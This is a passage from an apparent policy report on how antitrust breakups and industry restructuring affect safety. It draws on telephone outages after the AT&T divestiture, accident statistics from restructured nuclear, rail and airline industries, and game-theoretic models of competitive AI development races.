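Before the breakup, AT&T planned the national network, set its technical standards, supplied most of the equipment and decided how to reroute calls when something broke. The armed forces depended on this network, including to control nuclear weapons. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling 1983), an army colonel's study of the settlement, describes how the Defense Department fought to keep the network whole. In February 1981 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger wrote to the Attorney General to oppose any divestiture that would disrupt it, and he later told a Senate committee that he wanted the antitrust suit dismissed.

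In a paper dated 30 June 1981, the department's lawyers and communications staff argued that the Bell companies would lose most of their incentive to plan together once they had separate owners. They thought no contract could make up for the slower response in an emergency. They predicted "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect", because they expected joint planning to nearly disappear over time.

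AT&T had helped prepare the paper, which it then used as evidence in its defence. Judge Harold Greene, who presided over the case, was sharply critical at first but admitted the paper because it matched what the Defense Department had long said. He later cited evidence that AT&T had also drafted a letter the Secretary of Defense sent in 1953 to get the previous antitrust suit dropped. The department did depend on the network, but AT&T influenced how it described the danger.

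After AT&T and the Justice Department settled in January 1982, the Defense Department stopped fighting the breakup and asked for safeguards. The decree required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Judge Greene agreed that the Defense Department had legitimate questions about what resources this contact would have, who would pay for it, and whether it could give the companies orders in a crisis. The decree allowed but did not require the companies to share a central engineering organisation. They set one up, Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), and owned it jointly.

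### Replacing the single manager

In September 1982, three weeks after the court approved the settlement, President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of up to 30 senior executives from communications, computing and defence companies. According to the committee's own history, NSTAC (2006), in May 1983 it recommended a joint operations centre for government and industry. The National Coordinating Center opened on 3 January 1984, two days after the breakup took effect.

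*Learning to Live With Divestiture* (Rudigier, 1985), an essay for the Army War College, describes how the centre worked. Representatives of a dozen communications companies and trade bodies sat there with terminals linked to their own operating centres. If a federal agency could not get an urgent circuit installed or repaired, it could take the problem to the centre, whose staff sorted it out with the companies. The staff helped in more than 40 cases in the first year and began writing plans for disasters such as a California earthquake.

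Service on routine orders worsened more. The Defense Department's wait for a new long-distance circuit rose from about 30 days before the breakup to 160 days after it. Rudigier blames the division of responsibilities among companies that had too few staff and no procedures for the new arrangement. The predicted short-term harm therefore occurred, at least for the department as a customer.

Rudigier was more hopeful about the long term. With several competing networks, a call would have more routes after an attack if the networks could work together. But he expected AT&T to build less solidly. Under the old regulation, it could recover the cost of thick concrete and spare capacity through its approved rates, whereas now it risked losing customers to cheaper competitors.

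### Everyday service after 1984

The FCC began publishing a regular survey of Bell's service in 1976 but dropped it in 1981. In December 1983, days before the breakup, it ordered the local Bell companies to start reporting again. Curry, Kraushaar and colleagues discuss what regulators learned from the results. Rowland Curry found hardly any measurements that covered the periods both before and after the breakup. In Texas, where one company's records were continuous, he saw no significant effect on installation, repair or operator services. Customers' trouble reports per hundred lines fell sharply in 1984, but only because the company had changed how it counted troubles and lines.

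The new FCC data began in 1985 and covered five measures: customer satisfaction, the wait for a dial tone, sound quality, on-time service orders, and calls that failed or met a blocked line. Jonathan Kraushaar of the FCC scored 18 Bell companies on whether each measure had improved between the end of 1985 and the first half of 1988. Of the 90 scores, 60 show an improvement, 15 a decline, and 15 no change or missing data. On average, the companies got slightly worse at filling residential orders on time. Several measures also dipped in late 1989, possibly because of a strike.

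These figures are encouraging, but other contributors to the volume object that Kraushaar's method counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. The baseline is also nearly two years too late, so if service had dropped in 1984 and then recovered, the FCC would have recorded only the recovery.

The choice of measures was a bigger problem for safety. In the old switching offices, heavy traffic lengthened the wait for a dial tone, so the delay was a useful warning sign. Kraushaar pointed out that an electronic switch was more likely to fail all at once. Companies could therefore score well on everyday service while the risk of a rare, very large failure increased.

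### The signalling failures of June and July 1991

By 1991 the local companies were installing Signaling System 7. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Outages Show Hazards of New Technology* explains that, before connecting a call, the system sends a message over a separate data network to check whether the line at the other end is free. Calls connect faster, and calls to busy lines don't occupy a circuit. But if the computers that relay these messages fail, customers may be unable to call even though every cable and telephone is intact.

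The relay computers failed in Los Angeles on 10 June 1991, and then several more times between 26 June and 2 July. The Deseret News gives these figures for the later failures:

| Date | Area | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Washington, D.C., Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
| 26 June | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours |
| 1 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
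| 1 July | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 3 hours |

The usual total of about 12 million customers counts Pittsburgh twice.

DSC Communications, the Texas manufacturer that supplied the relay computers, had changed their software at one customer's request and sent the new version to five of the seven regional Bell companies between December 1990 and April 1991. Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software* reprints a *Washington Post* article that quotes a DSC vice president telling Congress that the company had skipped its normal four months of testing because the change was so small. DSC and Bellcore later found that a programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in a line of code meant to fix an earlier mistake.

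DSC's computers were supposed to route calls around minor faults, such as a broken circuit board. Because of the error, they responded to such faults with floods of false messages that crowded out the real ones. Other relay computers acted on the false messages and spread the trouble. Customers who could not get through kept redialling, which added to the load.

The breakup may have contributed to the outages by affecting how the companies bought and tested equipment. Afterward, the regional companies bought more from outsiders such as DSC and less from Western Electric. DSC decided on its own that the change to its equipment did not need full testing, and its customers installed the change without finding the error.

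The economist Eli Noam told Congress in October 1991 about incentives that could make telephone networks less reliable (*Network Reliability and Regulatory Oversight*). Competition had brought new services and software faster, with less time for testing. Calls also passed through several companies' networks, and nobody was responsible for the whole route. A company could let its own part deteriorate to the level of the least reliable network on the route, since customers had trouble telling whose equipment had failed.

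This explanation is plausible, but the breakup did not stop anyone from testing. Any of the five regional companies could have tried the software on a small part of its network first. The old Bell System might not have done better, because a single supplier might have sent the same faulty change to every Bell company in the country.

The evidence is stronger that the breakup disrupted warnings between phone companies. Pacific Bell's system failed in Los Angeles 16 days before Bell Atlantic's failed around Washington, but nobody officially told Bell Atlantic, and its key operations staff apparently did not know. FCC investigators thought the companies could have avoided or at least limited the later failures by sharing what they knew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms’ Failure to Share Information*. American companies were also unaware of similar failures abroad.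 Before 1984, Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic's local companies all belonged to AT&T, which would have had good reason to pass the warning on. The investigators nonetheless saw virtually no sign that the American telephone system as a whole had become less reliable.

### AT&T's own collapse in January 1990

Eighteen months earlier, AT&T had suffered an even larger failure in the long-distance network it kept after the breakup. On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, about half of the calls on that network failed, and AT&T needed nine hours to restore normal service. It carried more than 70% of the country's long-distance traffic at the time.

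Burke's *All Circuits are Busy Now* (1995) reconstructs the failure. A switch in New York briefly took itself out of service for routine maintenance and signalled the others to stop sending it calls. When it came back, it sent out two messages less than a hundredth of a second apart. The second reached another switch before that switch had finished updating its records, and a misplaced instruction in the software made the receiving switch overwrite important data. That switch detected the damage and reset itself, and when it came back it triggered the same fault in other switches. All 114 of AT&T's long-distance switches ran the same software, so the resets spread across the network.

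AT&T had installed this software in December after what Burke calls rigorous testing, and it worked through the busy Christmas season without trouble. The faulty feature was meant to make the network more reliable by providing a backup, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). AT&T's competitors Sprint and MCI had no comparable failure. Their customers could still make long-distance calls, and some AT&T customers could too by dialling a competitor's access code.

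Single management therefore did not prevent a collapse, even in a company with its own laboratories, factories and national control centre. It also made the consequences worse in one respect, because the same flaw was present throughout the network. Businesses that all rely on one AI model would be exposed in the same way, whether or not an antitrust authority had broken up its developer.

The breakup may still have contributed to the collapse. Noam attributed the collapse partly to competition, which encouraged companies to introduce new features quickly. Single management may also have helped AT&T find the fault. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that the company had traced the problem to one program by the next day. In 1991 the regional companies and DSC took until 5 July to identify the error that caused the failures of 26 June, although that error may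 have been harder to find.

AT&T had another serious failure on 17 September 1991, losing most of its long-distance service in New York for more than seven hours. The company told the FCC that its staff had not followed company procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*. Air traffic controllers lost radar and radio links, and airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights. Noam thought the Federal Aviation Administration shared the blame. In his view, a bank has a reason to pay for backup lines because it loses business when its telephone lines fail, but a government agency on a tight budget may decide to go without them.

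In 1998 a software upgrade brought down AT&T's public data network when the trouble spread to 145 other switches (Los Angeles Times, 1998). AT&T had already spun off its equipment business, so this failure is weaker evidence about integrated firms than its 1990 failure.

### GAO's count of outages

After the 1991 failures, a House subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, how often telephone networks failed, which the FCC did not know. For *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), GAO surveyed 15 companies that controlled more than 93% of local lines and three that had almost 89% of the long-distance market. It asked about every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or longer.

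The companies reported 1,006 outages, which affected 69.3 million customers and lasted 3.6 hours on average. A customer who lost service twice counts twice. These were the causes:

| Cause | Outages | Customers affected (millions) | Average duration (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 273 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Software | 198 | 37.0 | 2.2 |
| Cut cables | 157 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Telephone company errors | 148 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
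| Supplier errors | 52 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Natural events | 45 | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| Other or combined causes | 133 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Software caused a fifth of the outages, but those outages affected more than half of all affected customers. One software failure in 1990 affected 21.7 million customers. GAO does not name it, but it was almost certainly AT&T's network failure that January, which would mean the largest failure in the survey happened at a company that wrote its own software.

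The rest of the survey is less favourable to the new arrangement. Excluding that one failure, the number of affected customers more than doubled, from 15.1 million in 1990 to 32.5 million in 1991. The number of outages rose only from 487 to 519, but eight of those in 1991 affected at least half a million customers, compared with two in 1990. One bad year does not establish a trend, and several of the largest failures in 1991 came from the same DSC software.

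Technology also made large failures more likely. In 1980 the major local companies used computers to switch calls in 26% of their offices, and they expected to reach 94% by 1994. They increased their fibre-optic cable from half a million miles in 1986 to more than three million by the end of 1990. Fewer switches and cables now carried more of the traffic. Noam told Congress that two fibres could carry 80,000 calls at once, so one careless digger could cut off far more people than before. The companies would have adopted these technologies even without the breakup, though perhaps more slowly.

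Regulators were changing the companies' incentives at about the same time. The old rate-of-return regulation had encouraged telephone companies to build more backup capacity than they needed. Under the price caps that were replacing it, a company could keep more of what it saved by cutting maintenance. Noam reports that service in New York State got worse after regulators froze rates, then improved once they monitored service more closely. Price regulation may therefore have caused some of the apparent effects of the breakup.

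### Mandatory outage reports

No federal rule required telephone companies to report major failures until February 1992. That month the FCC ordered them to notify it within 90 minutes of the start of any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for half an hour or more, and to send a full report within 30 days. The FCC had already set up the Network Reliability Council, in which the heads of most major telephone companies worked with equipment makers, customers and state regulators on ways to prevent outages.

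The council soon recommended lowering the reporting threshold to 30,000 customers and adding failures that affected emergency calls, airports, nuclear plants or major military sites. Companies began reporting these outages voluntarily in June 1992, and the FCC made the reports mandatory in 1994. It also required each final report to identify the root cause and discuss whether the council's recommended practices could have prevented the outage. The FCC (1994) said it would use the reports to see whether companies followed those practices and whether the practices worked.

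An industry committee circulated the reports almost as soon as they came in, so a company could check its own equipment for a fault that had just disabled another company's. A warning like Pacific Bell's in June 1991 would now have reached Bell Atlantic. Noam had called for this kind of reporting duty and compared it to airlines reporting problems with an aircraft to help others that fly the same model.

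Survey answers from 39 communications companies, reported in the FCC's *Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team Technical Paper* (1996), suggest that companies did not share the causes of outages widely without a reporting rule. The local and long-distance telephone companies, which had to report outages, also shared the causes with one another, while most mobile telephone companies, which had no such duty, kept the information within their own corporate group. The rule may not explain the whole difference, because the local and long-distance companies had also inherited Bell's habits and some older industry forums. The FCC team only encouraged the other companies to share causes, and the FCC did not require outage reports from them until 2004.

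Congress also considered a bill that would have made the FCC set and enforce reliability standards. The House Subcommittee on Telecommunications and Finance's *Telephone network reliability* (1992) covers hearings on the bill, which did not become law. *Quality of Service for the Local Operating Companies Aggregated to the Holding Company Level* (Kraushaar, 1998) shows that the FCC was still publishing companies' results without setting standards for them. Complaints per million lines had generally fallen in the latest figures, but some companies still had persistent problems. Kraushaar warned against relying on new equipment alone, because good service also depended on having enough capable staff. The FCC had changed several definitions over the years, so even these later figures are not fully comparable over time.

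### Judging the prediction without a baseline

The earliest comparison of large outages starts in 1990. At the FCC's original threshold of 50,000 customers, there were 24 outages between April and September of that year, 43 in the same months of 1991 and 54 in 1992. Some of this increase may come from a change in how outages were counted. The 1990 and 1991 figures come from companies searching their old records for GAO's survey, while the 1992 figure comes from reports they had to file at the time. Companies could easily have missed more outages in the survey.

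Experts disagreed even then about whether the network was becoming more or less resilient. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in a 1989 report that the public telephone network was increasingly vulnerable. NSTAC reviewed that report and concluded in March 1990, two months after AT&T's network collapse, that the network was becoming more survivable because the country now had three major long-distance companies. NSTAC's members ran companies in the industry, so they had an interest in reaching that conclusion. But both views could be right. A country with three networks can better withstand the loss of one, but each network can still fail more severely because so much traffic depends on a few switches and a single version of the software.

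The Defense Department was wrong about the worst outcome. Joint planning did not disappear, and ordinary telephone service held up well. Large outages may have increased moderately, and the breakup may have caused part of any increase. The department was right that companies with separate owners would not automatically do everything that AT&T had done for the whole network.

The government had a replacement for AT&T's role in emergencies ready within two days of the breakup because the Defense Department had campaigned for one. The FCC did not require companies to report failures in a way that let others learn from them until eight years later, after two summers of newspaper stories about telephone outages.

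## Accident statistics from other restructured industries

In nuclear power, railways and airlines, unlike in telephony, authorities counted failures before and after a restructuring. Legislators and regulators restructured these industries, not antitrust courts, but the changes resembled antitrust remedies, so the results are still relevant. US utilities sold reactors to new owners, Britain put railway track and trains under separate companies, and the United States let new airlines compete with established ones. Critics of all three feared that companies under commercial pressure would cut spending on safety. None of the changes gave anyone a dangerous technology they had lacked before, so the statistics are evidence about accidents but not about proliferation.

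In all three industries, the government stopped controlling prices, entry or ownership but kept a safety regulator that could inspect and punish companies. This may be why the accident records held up as well as they did.

### US nuclear plants under new owners

Most US reactors once belonged to utilities whose regulated prices covered their costs. From the late 1990s, as electricity markets opened to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare these reactors with the half that stayed under price regulation. She also controlled for differences in technology and size. She looked at several measures of safety:

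- "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction
- fires
- escalated enforcement actions by the safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)
- workers' exposure to radiation

All of them improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. In a summary of the paper, Hausman (2014) cautions that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare.

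The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity. Running for more hours could have meant more accidents. Hausman thinks the new owners improved maintenance because a reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of shutdown costs its owner a lot of profit. A utility guaranteed to recover its costs had less to lose from a shutdown.

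This incentive applies only to faults that interrupt production. An AI developer loses money when its service crashes, but it may lose nothing when a customer uses its model to attack someone else. Hausman similarly argues that the profit motive alone is not enough to keep reactors safe, because the law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe. Her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

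The improvement may be smaller than Hausman found. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with her data and methods and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). They disagree about whether safety improved, but neither side found that it got worse. Initiating events are only a rough guide to the risk of a meltdown, which nobody can measure from these data.

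The sales also moved many reactors to more experienced operators. The NRC's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 study by Vicki Bier and colleagues, noted that most buyers so far were utilities with long nuclear experience, and that some planned to acquire whole fleets of reactors. A large fleet can support specialists that a single plant could not afford. Restructuring therefore concentrated the ownership of reactors, even as it separated them from power lines. Splitting an AI developer into two competitors would instead divide its safety specialists, so the nuclear result offers little reassurance about that kind of breakup.

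The American experience may not be typical either. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors in 38 countries and found that restructuring was associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none elsewhere. He measured how much the plants ran and did not assess their safety.

### British railways after privatisation

From April 1994 the British government divided British Rail, which had run both track and trains, into about 100 organisations and privatised them. Under this structural separation, Railtrack owned the track and signals, while other companies ran the trains.

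Andrew Evans, a specialist in transport risk, asked how many accidents there would have been if British Rail's earlier progress had continued. He fitted a trend to the years 1967 to 1993, assuming that accidents per train-kilometre fell by a constant percentage each year, and extended it to 2003. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, compares the result with what happened, and does the same for Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987:

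| Type of accident | Expected | Observed | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1994–2003: fatal collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Britain, 1994–2003: other fatal accidents, such as a train striking a track worker | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Japan, 1987–2006: all train accidents, fatal or not | 452 | 331 | −121 (70) |

Evans considers the results strong evidence that privatisation did not make railways more dangerous, though he does not claim that it made them safer. His conclusion is fair for the second row, but the first row is the one people worried about. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 12 fewer accidents than expected to about 8 more, so the data can't rule out a serious deterioration.

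Counting accidents also hides how severe they were. More people died in British train accidents after privatisation than the trend predicted, because a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in October 1999. Evans had just finished his paper *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* and had to raise its estimate of future deaths before publication. He sees no reason to blame privatisation for the collision's severity. The Japanese figures also count the 2005 derailment at Amagasaki, which killed 107 people, as one accident.

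The derailment at Hatfield, north of London, is better evidence that privatisation created new dangers. On 17 October 2000 an express train left the track at about 115 miles per hour. Phillips's *Remembering Hatfield* reports that four passengers died and more than 70 people were injured. Existing fatigue cracks had caused a rail to break into pieces. Railtrack owned the rail, but a contractor, Balfour Beatty, was responsible for inspecting and maintaining it. Engineering X's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield rail crash* recounts that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the railway safety regulator, found that Balfour Beatty had not managed this work effectively. HSE also faulted Railtrack's management of the contractor. HSE's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* lists responsibility for managing and maintaining the line among the issues behind the root causes. Building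 magazine reported that a court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million.

An opinion article in The Spectator goes further and attributes four major crashes, including Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield, to the changes in the industry. This doesn't necessarily contradict Evans, because divided responsibility could have caused some accidents while better equipment and working practices prevented others. His totals show that the combined result was tolerable, but they don't show that the division did no harm.

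Later events help to show which division was the problem. Railtrack collapsed in 2001, and its successor, Network Rail, took track maintenance back from the contractors within a few years. Track and trains stayed under separate companies. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, reported that 2019 was the twelfth calendar year in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. Separating track from trains was therefore compatible with a very good safety record, at least once the track's owner also maintained it. In-house maintenance could still fail. In 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England because a set of points had deteriorated, killing one passenger (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Report 20/2008*, 2008).

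### US airlines after 1978

Before 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which US airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. It received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines between 1950 and 1974 and granted none. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended this system, and more than 100 airlines entered the industry over the next eight years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) remained responsible for safety.

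Accident rates had been falling for decades and kept falling. Major airlines had 0.53 accidents per 100,000 departures from 1975 to 1978 and 0.39 from 1979 to 1989, according to FAA figures in the NRC study. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found weak evidence that the rate fell faster than its earlier trend. Airlines also ran their engines longer between overhauls without more engine failures, so some of the earlier maintenance had probably been unnecessary.

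Some warning signs appeared in the late 1980s. Pilot error caused accidents twice as often from 1986 to 1988 as in the first seven years after deregulation, though still less often than before deregulation. Air travel had grown quickly, and major airlines were hiring less experienced pilots.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied whether airlines become less safe when they earn less money. She used data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left after running costs. Using the previous year's margin avoids counting profits that fell because of the accidents. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

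A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, though this estimate just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline's good years with its own bad years, which makes it less likely that good managers produce both profits and safety. It was strongest among the smaller airlines, and there was no clear relationship among the largest. Rose suggests that the FAA may supervise large airlines more closely, or that these airlines may be able to raise money more easily in a bad year.

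Later research by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University complicates this picture. He examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, according to BYU. Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reports that he found accidents were most frequent when airlines were close to their profit targets, and less frequent when they were far above or below them. A manager who can just reach a target may be more tempted to economise than one who has already missed it. If so, the financial danger from a remedy depends on how close it leaves firms to their profit targets, as well as on whether it reduces profits.

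Because many antitrust remedies aim to bring in new competitors, the safety record of new airlines is also relevant. One study of the first years after deregulation estimated that the risk of death was about twelve times as high on a new airline as on an established one. But this estimate rested on three fatal accidents at new airlines, one of them at a former charter company with long experience of flying jets. Another study found no difference. The GAO has firmer evidence. It found that new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures from 1990 to 1994, compared with 0.36 for established ones. The rate was higher only after an airline's first year. The GAO suspected that fleets had grown faster than the companies' ability to manage them. A new AI developer could have the same trouble if its customers and models increased faster than its safety staff.

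### Does a standing safety regulator explain the record?

The NRC study also covers US freight railways and British nuclear power, which allows a slightly wider comparison:

| Industry | Safety regulator around the time of the change | Safety record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | NRC kept its powers but lost about 15% of its staff from 1993 to 2000 | No worse, perhaps better |
| British railways | HSE kept its inspectors and powers | Fatal train accidents close to the earlier trend, other fatal accidents well below it |
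| US airlines | FAA kept its powers but lost inspectors | Accident rates kept falling |
| US freight railways | Regulator gained powers and did more inspections | Fewer deaths |
| British nuclear power | Regulator hired some extra staff in advance | Better on several measures, with concerns about staff cuts |

All five industries kept a regulator, and none had a clear overall decline in safety. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because none of them restructured without a regulator. Some regulators were stronger than others, but the overall safety record did not vary with their strength. The FAA is the hardest case for the hypothesis, because accident rates fell even as it went from 4.5 inspectors per airline in 1976 to 1.5 in 1985.

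Other explanations fit these cases too. Aircraft were becoming safer anyway. US freight railways became more profitable after Congress freed their prices in 1980, and they spent much more on their track. Subsidies protected British nuclear companies from the worst financial pressure. Any of these could have offset harm from restructuring, with or without a strong regulator.

Evidence from within the industries gives the hypothesis more support. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that US reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. Regulators presumably spent longer on the applications that worried them most, which would tend to hide any safety benefit of longer reviews, although a long review may also reflect political opposition. The FAA inspected ValuJet, a low-cost airline, about a third as often as other large new airlines, although ValuJet's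 incident rate was 40% above average. In 1996 a ValuJet aircraft crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and weak FAA oversight contributed to the crash.

The ValuJet and Hatfield accidents happened under regulators with inspection powers, so having a regulator is not enough to prevent accidents. It may still be necessary, particularly for dangers that cost the company little. The regulator's actions during restructuring also seem to matter. After privatisation, Britain's nuclear inspectors began requiring companies to get approval before making large staff cuts or using many more contractors. The US railway regulator proposed a similar review of mergers. Under both approaches, a company had to show that it had a plan for staying safe while it reorganised, but could still choose its own structure.

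All of this rests on very few cases. Evans reports that when Egan and colleagues reviewed research on privatisation and health and safety in developed countries in 2007, they found 13,359 possibly relevant titles but only 11 studies with usable findings. They found no robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries. But these studies mostly measure fairly common accidents, and an increase in the risk of rare disasters could go unnoticed for years. If a restructuring doubled the risk of a disaster from once in a hundred years to once in fifty, there would still be about an 80% chance of no disaster in the first ten years.

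## Formal models of competition and safety

Economists use mathematical models to study disasters too rare to show up in accident records. They state their assumptions and work out what firms would do in their own interest. A model can show which assumptions make a remedy dangerous, and a court could then ask whether those assumptions hold. It can't establish how dangerous the remedy is, because the result depends on assumptions the modeller chose.

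### A race to build the first AI

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

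A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity would mostly reflect how much profit the losers miss out on.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that a team gains little by cutting precautions. If µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by cutting precautions.

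Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Teams stop lowering s when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if µ/(en) is more than 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by lowering s.

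If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

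More teams raise the risk in every row, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. If capabilities are public, the same change raises it from 8% to 19%. The public case is probably closer to reality because AI developers publish test scores for the models they release, although they often keep their newest models to themselves for a while.

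The race is bad for the teams as well. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this model. For two teams in the bottom row of the table, the payoff is 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Neither does, because the other could then win by taking slightly fewer precautions.

### The number of developers and the gap between them

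A remedy may increase competition by adding developers or by bringing the existing ones closer together, two effects that people often don't separate. In the case where capabilities are public, only bringing developers closer together changes safety.

Call the leader's advantage Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a level of safety at least Δ below the leader's. It would then win a prize worth about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if s × e is greater than Δ. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the runner-up is tempted to undercut it. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, the runner-up has 0.6, and e = 1:

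| Change | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Five new developers, all weaker than the runner-up | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A licence raises the runner-up to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| A breakup creates two equal leaders | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Real developers have other reasons to take precautions, such as liability and the wishes of their staff, so the ranking of the rows is more informative than the percentages. In the model, helping the second-best developer is much more dangerous than helping five weak ones. The number of teams affected the bottom row of the earlier table only because capabilities were random, which made a close finish more likely with more teams. An antitrust order isn't random, because someone decides which developers it helps.

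To isolate the effect of the number of labs, a model has to hold the gap between them fixed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that all labs are equally advanced. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab therefore considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and that share shrinks as more labs enter. Each new lab also adds a rival from which the others can take the prize.

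In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so the figures are illustrative. Gan also assumes in this scenario that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

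Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, which describes a new entrant better than a breakup, since a breakup divides what already exists. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, keep the industry's total resources fixed and find that dividing them among more firms still shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that such a firm reasons that a disaster would hurt it whether or not it took part. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources makes the race safer, because some of those resources go to safety. In this model, a breakup that left a few well-funded developers would be less worrying than one that left many poorly funded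 ones.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If followers can cause one too, a wide gap creates a danger of its own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. The game was simplified, so this is weak evidence about companies, but it is a reason to doubt that protecting a leader's advantage makes everybody more careful.

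### How forced licensing changes the prize

Forced licensing can narrow the leader's lead (Δ), but it also reduces what a developer gains by winning. This lowers enmity (e), because a loser that can license the winner's technology has less to fear. The leader's safety equals Δ/e, so a smaller lead reduces safety and lower enmity raises it. If a licence cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.3 and enmity from 1 to 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the lead falls to 0.1 with the same cut in enmity, safety drops to 0.2. In this model, licensing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

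Licensing looks better in Gan's model because there is no gap to narrow. Halving the effect of early arrival on a lab's odds of winning cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. In an extreme case, every lab publishes its capability research immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each lab bears the full danger of its own discoveries, so the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, which lowers the risk to 6%.

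An antitrust authority should be careful with this result. Gan points out that publication is delayed in practice, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings. The model also covers only accidents and loss of control, not deliberate misuse of the published research.

### Developers that respond to each other

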